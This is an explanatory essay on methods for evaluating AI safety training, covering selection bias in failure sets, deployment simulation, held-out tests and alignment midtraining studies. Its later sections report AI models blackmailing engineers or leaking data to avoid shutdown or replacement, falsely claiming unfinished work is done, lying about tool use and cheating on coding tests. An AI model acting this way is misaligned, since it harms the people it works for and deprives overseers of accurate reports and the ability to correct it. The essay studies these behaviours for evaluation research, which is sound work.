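In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) study training data by choosing test questions on which a model shows some behaviour, altering the pretraining documents that seem relevant to those questions, and retraining the model from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained network. For their experiments on knowledge, they chose questions that an OLMo 2 model first answered correctly at a particular checkpoint. To avoid choosing lucky answers, they also required the model to keep answering correctly until a later checkpoint. Because of how the questions were chosen, the original model was certain to score 100 per cent on them.

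Nadkarni and colleagues then retrained the model on the original data, unchanged and in the same order. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, these control runs scored only 78 to 90 per cent on the chosen questions. They attribute the variation between identical runs to noise from spreading the training over many processors.

Without the control runs, Nadkarni and colleagues would have greatly overestimated some effects. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, their seven-billion-parameter model scored 65.3 per cent after they replaced the documents that a keyword search had ranked as most relevant. That is 34.7 points below the original 100 per cent, but only 12.7 points below the control runs, which averaged 78.0 per cent, so nearly two thirds of the apparent effect would have come from selection. They repeated the training three times in each condition. In a related experiment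 on simple facts, they repeated it five times and also checked the questions they hadn't targeted, where accuracy barely changed. This design is a sound way to use selected items, although the measured effect applies only to questions that the original run had learned by that point.

### When the new model fails on different prompts

Fresh responses give the company an unbiased estimate of model A's failure rate on the 680 prompts, but comparing A with another model on those prompts is still unfair. Suppose that model B also has a weak spot of 1,000 prompts, with no overlap with A's. B fails half the time on those prompts and 2 per cent of the time on the rest, so both models have an overall failure rate of 6.8 per cent. On A's failure set, however, A fails 37 per cent of the time and B only about 3 per cent. If the company had collected B's failures instead, the two figures would have been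 reversed.

The advantage to B depends on how far the weak spots overlap:

| Prompts in both weak spots | B's overall failure rate | B's failure rate on the 680 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (identical weak spots) | 6.8% | 37% |
| 500 | 6.8% | 20% |
| 100 (the overlap expected by chance) | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 0 | 6.8% | 3.4% |

The sampling weights from the previous section explain the pattern. A prompt's chance of entering the set is proportional to p_A(x), model A's failure probability on it, so the weight w(x) is p_A(x) divided by A's average failure rate, p̄_A. For any model m with an average failure rate of p̄ₘ, the expected rate on the set is

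p̄ₘ + Cov(p_A, pₘ) / p̄_A

When m is A, the covariance is the variance of A's failure probabilities, and it adds 30.5 points to the true rate of 6.8 per cent. For a model B whose weak spot doesn't overlap A's, the covariance is negative and subtracts 3.4 points. Any training that moves failures to different prompts without making them rarer will therefore look like a success on A's failure set, and even training that makes failures more common can look like one. If B failed on 4 per cent of prompts outside its weak spot instead of 2, its overall failure rate would be 8.6 per cent, worse than A's, but it would still fail on only about 5 per cent of A's failure set.

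Researchers met this problem before chat assistants were common, when existing tests had become too easy for models and they wanted harder ones. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied it in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using four sets of questions and 18 models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Using each model in turn as the "adversary", they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations and removed the questions that the classifiers usually got right. They then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on the remaining questions.

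Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent on the full set, but none scored above 45 per cent on the set filtered with the strongest adversary. The ranking also changed from one adversary to the next. Almost every model fell in the ranking on the set filtered with its own base model, usually by several places, and none rose. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that part of this instability is noise, because scores close to chance are close to each other. But noise would not consistently lower the adversary's rank. They saw the same tendency in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool particular models. RoBERTa-Large, the adversary in the last two rounds, scored markedly below chance on those rounds.

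More recent checks have found smaller biases. A panel of models from five families helped choose the items in *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation. OpenAI's models scored no better on items chosen without the panel's OpenAI model, and Google's models gained 0.022 on items chosen without theirs, less than the sampling noise. The paper still advises caution about the grammar scores of panel models and their relatives. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused. This is selection on success, which could favour those families. A comparison of 15 models with 3 others found no significant difference (p = 0.30), but three models are too few to rule out a considerable bias. Using several models to choose the items probably helps, because no single model's weaknesses then determine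 the set.

Choosing prompts that a model failed also selects for the grader's mistakes. Suppose the company's grader wrongly labels 1 per cent of model A's honest responses as false claims. About 93 of the 10,000 original responses would be mislabelled this way, and they would make up 12 per cent of the failure set. If the grader misreads something about the prompt itself, such as an unusual log format, it will probably mislabel the new assistant's responses too, and honesty training won't remove those "failures". Phang and colleagues found a related problem in two of their question sets. The stronger the adversary used to filter the questions, the less human annotators had agreed on the right answers to those that remained. Some of those questions may have been hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled.

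The company can still use its failure set if it also tests a random sample of the prompts that model A passed. In the first example, A fails on 37.3 per cent of the 680 prompts when resampled and on 4.6 per cent of the 9,320 others. For model B with no shared weak spot, the figures are 3.4 and 7.0 per cent. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the original prompts, 0.068 and 0.932, gives 6.8 per cent for both models. This works only if the company recorded how many prompts A passed, and a folder of failures collected by staff over the years has no such record.

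### Predicting behaviour after a release

OpenAI has compared the two kinds of prompt on its own products. Its Challenging Prompts sets consist of real users' prompts that previously led a model to misbehave. In the system card for GPT-5.5 Instant (2026), the safety document published with that model, OpenAI explains that it built the sets around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that the error rates don't represent average traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well these sets predict a model's behaviour after release, compared with conversations not selected for failure.

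Their method, deployment simulation, starts with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the unreleased model write the next response. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of responses that show each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real conversations. One of the 20 categories, claiming to have completed a task without doing so, is very close to what the company's false-completion rate measures.

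The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It excludes business accounts, use through the API or the coding tool Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

Williams and colleagues made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and 5.2 in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they registered their forecasts and hypotheses on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

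Simulations using representative conversations best predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. They could be compared with Challenging Prompts in nine categories of disallowed content, such as harassment and sexual material. Across three releases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the Challenging Prompts in 7. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, unsafe responses to the Challenging Prompts on violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8 to 4.1 per cent, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 responses.

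The advantage is less decisive than it looks from the 12 to 7 score. Three of the six misses were ties on extremism, where no model failed any of the Challenging Prompts, so the set could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism the score is 9 to 7 out of 10, and over all 27 comparisons it is 20 to 16. The comparisons are also not independent, because the same nine categories recur across releases. The two methods may also differ in other ways than how the prompts were chosen, for example in the number of prompts or the details of grading. The result is consistent with an effect of selecting prompts on the outcome, but it doesn't show that selection was the cause.

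The failure sets were an even worse guide to how common a problem was. GPT-5 gave unsafe responses to 11.7 per cent of the Challenging Prompts on hate, but the rate in real conversations was about a thousand times lower, at 11.4 per 100,000 responses. To forecast GPT-5.4's rates from such figures, Williams and colleagues fitted a curve for each category to the results from the three earlier models. They scored each forecast by how improbable the actual number of cases would be if the forecast were right. The simulation scored better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). But they don't treat this as confirmation of their hypothesis, because they had corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

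They also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate (p = 0.66). For false claims of completion, the actual rate was 259 per 100,000 responses, which was closer to the previous rate of 256 than to the simulation's prediction of 281. The simulation was far better for lying about tools, where it predicted 198 and the rate rose from 65 to 207.

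Williams and colleagues emphasise that the simulation beat the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison is itself affected by selection on the outcome. The simple forecast assumes no change, so its error is exactly the size of the change, and choosing the categories with large changes means choosing the ones where it did badly. In the other nine categories the simulation won only three times. Before a release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change. (The comparison with the Challenging Prompts doesn't share this flaw, since neither of those methods assumes that rates stay the same.)

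The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous rate, 11.0, would have been a better guess. To find the cause, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software around the model. The change in users' conversations would have put the forecast off by a factor of at most about 2.5. Representative prompts are therefore not enough if the tools behave differently in the test.

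A set of earlier failures could not have included calculator hacking, because the behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues did find it when they ran an automated search for new problems on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. However, they made this check in retrospect and for only one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence about how many new problems such a search would miss.

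All of these results come from OpenAI testing its own method with its own models, graders and private data, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The team did publish results that count against the method, including the correction of a transcription error that had made the previous-rate forecast for invented facts look worse than it was. OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of 1.5 times and acknowledges that the largest errors are roughly ten times greater. It doesn't mention that the method failed to beat the previous-rate forecast over all 20 categories.

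### Testing with public conversations

An outside tester who wants representative prompts can't use OpenAI's logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered people free access to ChatGPT models in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations at random and had five OpenAI models write a new final response to each. They compared the rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour in these responses with estimates from real use.

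The old conversations were surprisingly informative. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95 per cent of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That margin is wide, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude. Within a category, the ranking of models on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. Williams and colleagues, who used three of the models, found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than chance but still often wrong.

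In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, including lying about tools and claiming to have completed unfinished tasks, prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably account for most of this figure, because the average error across all eight categories of misalignment, which include these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The predictions were probably poor because WildChat contains little agentic work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted only of a greeting.

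This limit is important for the company's honesty claim because false completion is one of the categories that public chats predict badly. A random sample of those chats would avoid selection on the outcome, but it still wouldn't be representative of the assistant's work. The company's own recent logs would be better, though even these go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its system prompts during that time may explain part of the variation.

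Agentic jobs are also harder to replay, because the files and websites that the old assistant worked with may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems is dangerous. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' replies. A third model, asked to tell simulated sessions from real ones, at first mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, once the second model had access to material such as the original session and a copy of the code from that time. OpenAI has since used deployment simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 report by the analyst firm Futurum Group.

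### When to use a failure set

The best reason to keep a test set built from known or suspected failures is to test for failures that are rare and serious. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one case. A set built from failures can test for the behaviour directly, and OpenAI presents the simulation as an addition to such tests. Developers can use the result to see whether the failure still happens in those situations, but they need other evidence to estimate how often it happens in real use.

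Failure sets also save effort when the effect is similar everywhere. If the honesty fine-tuning halved model A's failure rate on every prompt, the rate in fresh responses would fall from about 37 to 19 per cent on the failure set, and from 6.8 to 3.4 per cent on the full mix of prompts. The company would need about seven and a half times as many responses on the full mix to see the fall equally clearly. But this saving depends on the fine-tuning working equally well inside and outside the weak spot, which is part of what the company is trying to establish.

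Rerunning failed prompts is reasonable when the claim is about those failures. If a customer complains about 50 jobs, the company can rerun those jobs, provided it samples both assistants several times and doesn't count the original complaints as the old assistant's score. A persistent failure also refutes a claim that the new assistant never does something, but success on all 50 jobs proves much less. OpenAI cautions in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

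A tester can compare two models on difficult prompts without favouring either by using other models to select the prompts. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a set's difficulty by the model used to select it. For the honesty fine-tuning, the company could collect prompts that several unrelated assistants failed on, then generate fresh responses to them from the old and new versions of its own assistant. Selecting prompts with a still earlier version of that assistant would work poorly, because it probably shares more weak spots with the old version than with the fine-tuned one.

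## Does success near the training data show a general change?

Developers often keep part of their data out of training and use it as a test. This avoids selection on the outcome, but the held-out prompts may have the same author, topics and format as the training data. If they do, success on them doesn't show whether the effect is broad or narrow.

### Why holding out individual questions is not enough

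Suppose the company used a language model to write 4,000 conversations for its honesty fine-tuning, 20 from each of 200 outlines, such as "the user asks whether the tests pass, but the assistant could not run them". It sets aside 400 conversations at random for testing and trains on the rest. Each test conversation will almost certainly share its outline with at least one training conversation, because the chance that all 19 others from its outline were also set aside is less than one in a billion billion. The company therefore can't tell from this test whether the assistant reports its work honestly or has just learned how to respond to the 200 outlines.

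Setting aside 20 whole outlines, with all their conversations, takes no more work and makes a better test. But the same language model wrote those 20 outlines, following the same instructions as for the rest. If the user in every conversation asks directly whether the work is finished, an assistant that has only learned to answer that question more carefully will pass the test.

Two models can learn different things from identical examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the language model Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Each copy had first trained on synthetic documents, which were written by a language model. One copy's documents attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. After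 the fine-tuning, the affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the pro-America copy gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Held-out questions about cheese would probably not have shown any difference between the two copies.

In one experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) held out both clauses and layouts from fine-tuning. Their models act as dispatchers who assign crews to trading runs, and an invented charter with seven clauses determines the right crew. Some models first trained on documents about the whole charter, while control models trained on unrelated documents. The team then fine-tuned all the models on examples that applied only five of the clauses, in 90 layouts such as memos, tables and letters. They kept the other two clauses and ten other layouts for testing.

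With or without the charter documents, the models fully learned the five clauses used in fine-tuning, so a tester who had held out only the layouts would have reported almost perfect compliance. The models did much worse on the two clauses left out of fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, followed those clauses 53 per cent of the time with the charter documents and 19 per cent without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of these two clauses with general descriptions.

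In a related experiment, behaviour improved near the training data and got worse further away. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a version of the programming language with odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They trained models on documents about it and then fine-tuned them on code that demonstrated four of the rules. During fine-tuning, the models followed those four rules more often, but they followed four other rules, described only in the documents, less often. Most conditions in both experiments had a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the decline appeared in all three models tested.

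### Testing at several distances

To find out how far an effect extends, the company can test its assistant at several distances from the training data:

| Level | What differs from the training data | Example for the honesty fine-tuning | Explanation that success would count against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | Only the individual conversations | Unused conversations from the same generator | The assistant memorised particular answers |
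| New source | The author and the material behind the prompts | Chat prompts by engineers who never saw the training data | It learned the generator's habits |
| New format | The form of the response | Handover notes, or a status field in a database | It learned a way of phrasing chat replies |
| New kind of task | The work itself | Long jobs with tools, some of them impossible to finish | It learned to be careful only in short conversations |
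| Real use | The testers no longer design the situation | A random sample of recent customer jobs | The effect appears only in situations that testers invent |

Suppose the false-completion rate falls by 12 points on tests from the same source as the training data, by 11 on tests from a new source, by 3 in a new format, and not at all on long jobs with tools. The company could then claim that its assistant is more honest in ordinary chat replies.

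Ideally, each step changes only one thing. If the company goes straight from chat replies to long jobs with tools and the effect disappears, it won't know whether the cause was the length of the job, the tools or the subject matter. A test can also be close to the training data in topic but far from it in format, or the reverse.

An effect may also seem to disappear because the test can't detect it. If the old assistant almost never makes false claims on some kind of task, the new one can't make many fewer. Before concluding that the fine-tuning does nothing there, the company should check that the old rate is high enough to fall noticeably, and that the test can distinguish two models that clearly differ in honesty.

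A test is fully held out only if developers use it neither for training nor for choosing the method. If the company tries 30 versions of its fine-tuning data and keeps the one that scores best on a set of long jobs, it has used those jobs to choose its method. It then needs different long jobs for the final test, even though the assistant never trained on the first set.

### Training on documents about AI

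In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues made one claim that held up on questions from a new source and another that did not. They asked whether language models behave worse because their training data contain so many stories and articles about AI systems behaving badly. To find out, they trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, they added synthetic documents amounting to about 1 per cent of the data. In each document, an AI system faces a dilemma and either does what its developers would want (the aligned action) or does something like deceiving them or seizing resources (the misaligned action).

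The team tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions from texts about AI safety. It based 2,671 of them on blog posts, essays and podcasts, and for each of these questions the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. The other 1,503 questions were based on a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers before any post-training.

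| Added documents | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Aligned, throughout training | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Misaligned, throughout training | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Misaligned, only in midtraining | 67.2% | 59.8% |
| Misaligned, only in an extra stage after midtraining | 73.5% | 67.9% |

Aligned documents reduced misaligned answers by about 36 points on the questions with matching documents and by about 34 points on the textbook questions, so their benefit extends to scenarios from a new source. Including misaligned documents throughout training raised the rate of misaligned answers by 6 points on the matching questions but by only half a point on the textbook questions. If the team had tested only the matching questions, both effects would have seemed general.

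Models can generalise from misaligned documents. When Tice and colleagues added such documents only late in training, the rate of misaligned answers to the textbook questions rose by 20 or 28 points, nearly as much as on the matching questions. The late additions contained about 500 million tokens, a tenth of what the model given misaligned documents throughout training had seen. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They also found that the model given these documents throughout training began to produce misaligned answers less often early in midtraining, although it was still receiving the documents.

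The result for misaligned documents throughout training is also weak evidence of a difference between the two sets of questions. Each rate has a standard error of one or two points, which reflects variation between eight ways of presenting the questions. If the four rates were independent, the gap of 5.6 points between the two effects would have a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be due to chance. There was only one training run of each kind, so the standard errors also leave out variation between runs.

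In post-training, all the models received the same supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, which included safety examples. Afterwards, with no system prompt describing the assistant's role, the model without added documents gave misaligned answers to 29.2 per cent of the textbook questions. The rate was 9.6 per cent for the model with aligned documents added throughout training and 19.0 per cent for the model with misaligned documents added throughout. When misaligned documents were added only in midtraining, the rate was 37.9 per cent. Misaligned documents could therefore make the finished model look better or worse, depending on when it had trained on them.

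The textbook questions are also fairly close to the training documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them in the same two-choice format and on the same general subject, and they probably describe some of the same dilemmas. The documents resemble the questions too, since each describes an AI that chooses one action and explains why it avoided the other. Of the levels above, the textbook questions test only a new source. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that two-choice questions are simplistic and that their models are too small for realistic tests with tools.

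Several of their other results suggest a narrower effect. Adding fictional stories about admirable AI characters to midtraining reduced misaligned answers far less than adding the documents about specific dilemmas. This may be mainly because those documents resemble the questions, although stories also contain many tokens of plot and scenery. On a personality questionnaire covering traits such as openness and agreeableness, the models hardly differed. When they fine-tuned their four main models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining condition was consistently better at preventing this.

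### More distant tests on a larger model

The same kind of documents had much less consistent effects in a study with tests further from the training data. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three copies of a pretrained model similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues had released, another on 230,000 of the misaligned ones (about 340 million tokens in each case), and the third skipped this stage. All three then received reasoning training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering.

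On the two-choice questions, the aligned copy did best, followed by the copy not trained on the documents, and then the misaligned copy. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions. OpenAI also found that effects close to the training documents tended to disappear after reasoning training.

Seven further tests used chat prompts and covered areas such as compliance with the company's rules for model behaviour, deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT traffic, and blackmail. The aligned and misaligned copies had similar scores on five of them. Of the other two, the aligned copy did better on the blackmail test and the misaligned copy did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test. A tester who had compared only the aligned copy with the third copy might have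 credited the documents' good examples, even though documents with bad examples worked about as well. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about AI alignment, whether their examples were good or bad, may have made the subject more prominent for the model.

The agentic tests measured whether the models broke rules in secret or cheated on impossible coding problems. The aligned copy was the best of the three on some tests and the worst on another, and the average scores did not differ significantly. Reinforcement learning changed the scores more than the documents did, which suggests that the tests were not simply insensitive. But with only one run of each kind, it is hard to say how large an effect the team could have missed.

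These results don't refute the earlier study, because the two differ in several ways at once:

| | First study | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch | Similar to o4-mini, already pretrained |
| Documents | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million late, mixed with other data | About 340 million tokens, with no other data |
| Later training | Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, with safety examples | Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for reasoning, with no safety training |
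| Answers | From models without reasoning training | From models prompted to reason first |
| Main tests | Two-choice questions | Two-choice questions, chat and agentic tasks |

Any of these differences could have weakened the effect, and the kind of post-training is a good candidate. In a version of the dispatcher experiment with Gemma 4, Baines and colleagues used training examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice, then tested cases in which the two conflicted. After supervised fine-tuning, a model that had trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the advantage was only 8 points. Ordinary fine-tuning can also remove an effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that the advantage of a document-based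 value intervention disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction-tuning.

OpenAI lists other possibilities, including too few documents and the wrong point in training. It also did not check whether the documents made its models better at recognising tests. Its results count against a broader reading of the first study, that documents like these will make a reasoning model behave better in agentic work. They have little bearing on the narrower finding that such documents changed how 6.9-billion-parameter models answered two-choice questions. The order of the three copies on those questions supports that finding.

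### Training on the test's own scenarios

Experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how training on data similar to a test can make the test score uninformative. In 2025 the company reported that AI models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to prevent this. The researchers mainly used three "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, here through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases on average. The company had finished pretraining this model before it published the original scenarios, so the pretraining data could not have included accounts of them.

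The team first generated thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant resisted the temptation. This lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then produced better responses by giving the assistant extra instructions, such as to be honest and work within established rules, and removed those instructions before training. In these responses, the assistant tended to explain why misbehaving would be wrong. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent, and training on about 85 million tokens of them lowered it to about 1 per cent.

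The team achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens of quite different data, which they call "difficult advice". In these conversations, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for help, and the assistant gives a careful answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The assistant faces no dilemma itself and takes no action.

Training on 85 million tokens of scenarios similar to the honeypots and training on 3 million tokens of advice appeared equally effective when tested on the honeypots. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out measures of this kind.

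The honeypots were therefore much closer to one model's training data than to the other's. For the model trained on similar scenarios, a rate of 1 per cent showed little beyond success on a familiar type of problem, but for the model trained on advice, it showed that the effect extended to a new kind of task. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the score alone, so developers need to describe how close their training data came to the test.

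The way the team produced the advice data complicates the comparison with the honeypot data. They had Claude draft each prompt and response, improve the prompt, and then rewrite the response to fit the constitution more closely. Without the improved prompts, the misalignment rate was 2 per cent, within the error bars of the full version, but without the rewritten responses it was 19 per cent, hardly better than the original 22. The quality of the responses was therefore crucial, and being unlike the test was not enough to make the advice data work. A fairer test of whether dissimilar data generalise better would apply the same rewriting to the honeypot data and compare equal amounts of each.

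Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and had a blackmail rate near zero. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in many other ways, so the honeypot training may not explain the difference.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which generated the training data, trained the models and built the alignment assessment, and outsiders can't repeat the work on Claude. The team also used honeypot scores to compare many versions of the data and choose a method, so the honeypots are no longer a fully held-out test. The alignment assessment is a better test if the team didn't use it to make those choices. However, Kutasov and colleagues report several results that reflect badly on Anthropic's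 earlier training. They also say that a score of 0 per cent on the current tests does not guarantee safety in other situations, and that their methods may not work in the same way at other companies.

### From chat to agentic work

In the cheese study, Li and colleagues also tested whether training on chat could improve behaviour in agentic work. They first trained open models on documents about a specification of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them on conversations with a single question and answer. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68 to 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent for Qwen3-32B, averaged over four training runs. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning reduced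 the rates only to 48 and 14 per cent respectively.

This test is far from the fine-tuning data in format and kind of task, so it is much stronger evidence than a held-out set of conversations. But it is close in topic, because the team wrote the specification to give guidance on self-preservation and protecting one's own goals, the motives that the email scenarios exploit. To find out whether the effect extends to other topics, a tester would need agentic tasks with different temptations, such as claiming unfinished work is finished.

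Li and colleagues also found that their test eventually stopped distinguishing between methods. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misbehaviour with or without the documents. The documents may add nothing after that much fine-tuning, or they may still help in harder situations. The team says harder tests are needed to find out.

Training on chat does not always carry over to agentic settings. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of conversations without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but the Claude 4 models still misbehaved in agentic scenarios. The team now thinks gaps in the safety data were largely responsible.

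To test how much format matters, researchers took reinforcement learning tasks in which users made harmful requests, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. They left the users' requests unchanged, and the tools were never useful for the task. When training included these modified tasks, performance on the honeypots improved slightly faster, and the difference was statistically significant. Part of the gap between chat and agentic behaviour therefore seems to come from superficial features of the training data, which developers can easily vary.

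Asking a model about its values is a risky way to judge its agentic behaviour. In the main dispatcher experiment, Baines and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air on the charter documents and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and saving money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. In another version, the team replaced 2 per cent of the examples with ones that favoured saving money over the charter, and the rate dropped to 13 per cent. Yet in chat, the two models showed similar knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

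Kutasov and colleagues found a closer connection between answers and actions. They trained models on different amounts and mixtures of documents about the constitution. Models that remembered more of the constitution also did better on open-ended questions about their values and blackmailed less often. The two findings may be compatible, since chat answers could be a fair guide to how much a model has learned from documents but not to how later fine-tuning has changed its choices. Either way, a developer who wants to claim better agentic behaviour has to test that behaviour directly.

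### Reaching real use

None of these studies tested the last level, a representative sample of real use. OpenAI's test of deception came closest because it began with real ChatGPT conversations, but the team had selected ones that reliably led to deception. OpenAI's separate deployment simulation avoids this selection.

To test its honesty claim, the company could run the old and new assistants on copies of recent customer jobs, chosen at random and including the long ones. It should still run the tests closer to the training data. If the effect were 12 points on the generator's unused conversations and zero on customer jobs, those closer tests would show whether it disappeared with a new author, a new format or a new kind of task, and so which sort of training data to add. If the effect were equally large on both, the company would have good evidence for its general claim about current use,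 but not about kinds of work its customers haven't tried yet.

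## What should the trained model be compared with?

If the company runs its old and new assistants on the same random sample of customer jobs, it learns which one makes fewer false claims, but not whether the honesty fine-tuning caused the difference. The base model, tools, standing instructions or other fine-tuning data may also have changed. To isolate the effect of the honesty fine-tuning, the company has to train extra models solely for comparison.

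### The arms of the experiment

An arm is a group of models that all receive the same training. In the invented results below, every arm except the old release starts from the new base model and goes through the same later stages. The company tests all the arms on the same prompts, with the same tools and grader.

| Arm | Conversations added in fine-tuning | False-completion rate | Rival explanation it tests |
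|---|---|---|---|
| Old release | None | 17% | None |
| Control run | None | 13% | Other changes in the release lowered the rate |
| Placebo arm | Ordinary work conversations, equal in number and length to the honesty ones | 11% | Any extra fine-tuning would have helped |
| Full dose | All the honesty conversations | 8% | (the intervention itself) |
| Half dose | Half honesty, half ordinary | 9% | The full-dose result was a fluke |
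| Opposite content | Conversations in which the assistant always claims to have finished | 21% | Any conversations about finishing work would have helped |
| One ingredient removed | Honesty conversations, but none in which the assistant admits a failure | 11% | The admissions of failure don't matter |

The company would announce a fall of 9 points, from 17 to 8 per cent. But the rate in the control run is 13 per cent, so 4 of those points come from other changes in the release. The rate in the placebo arm is 11 per cent, so another 2 points come from extra fine-tuning of any kind. The honest reports account for the remaining 3 points.

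The control model has to go through the same later stages as the treated model, because those stages can hide an effect or bring it back. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compares models pretrained with and without leaked test questions. After 25 billion more tokens of clean pretraining, the advantage from the leak could shrink almost to zero. It then reappeared after supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, although neither stage contained leaked questions. A researcher who compared the models only at the end of pretraining could have concluded that the leak no longer mattered.

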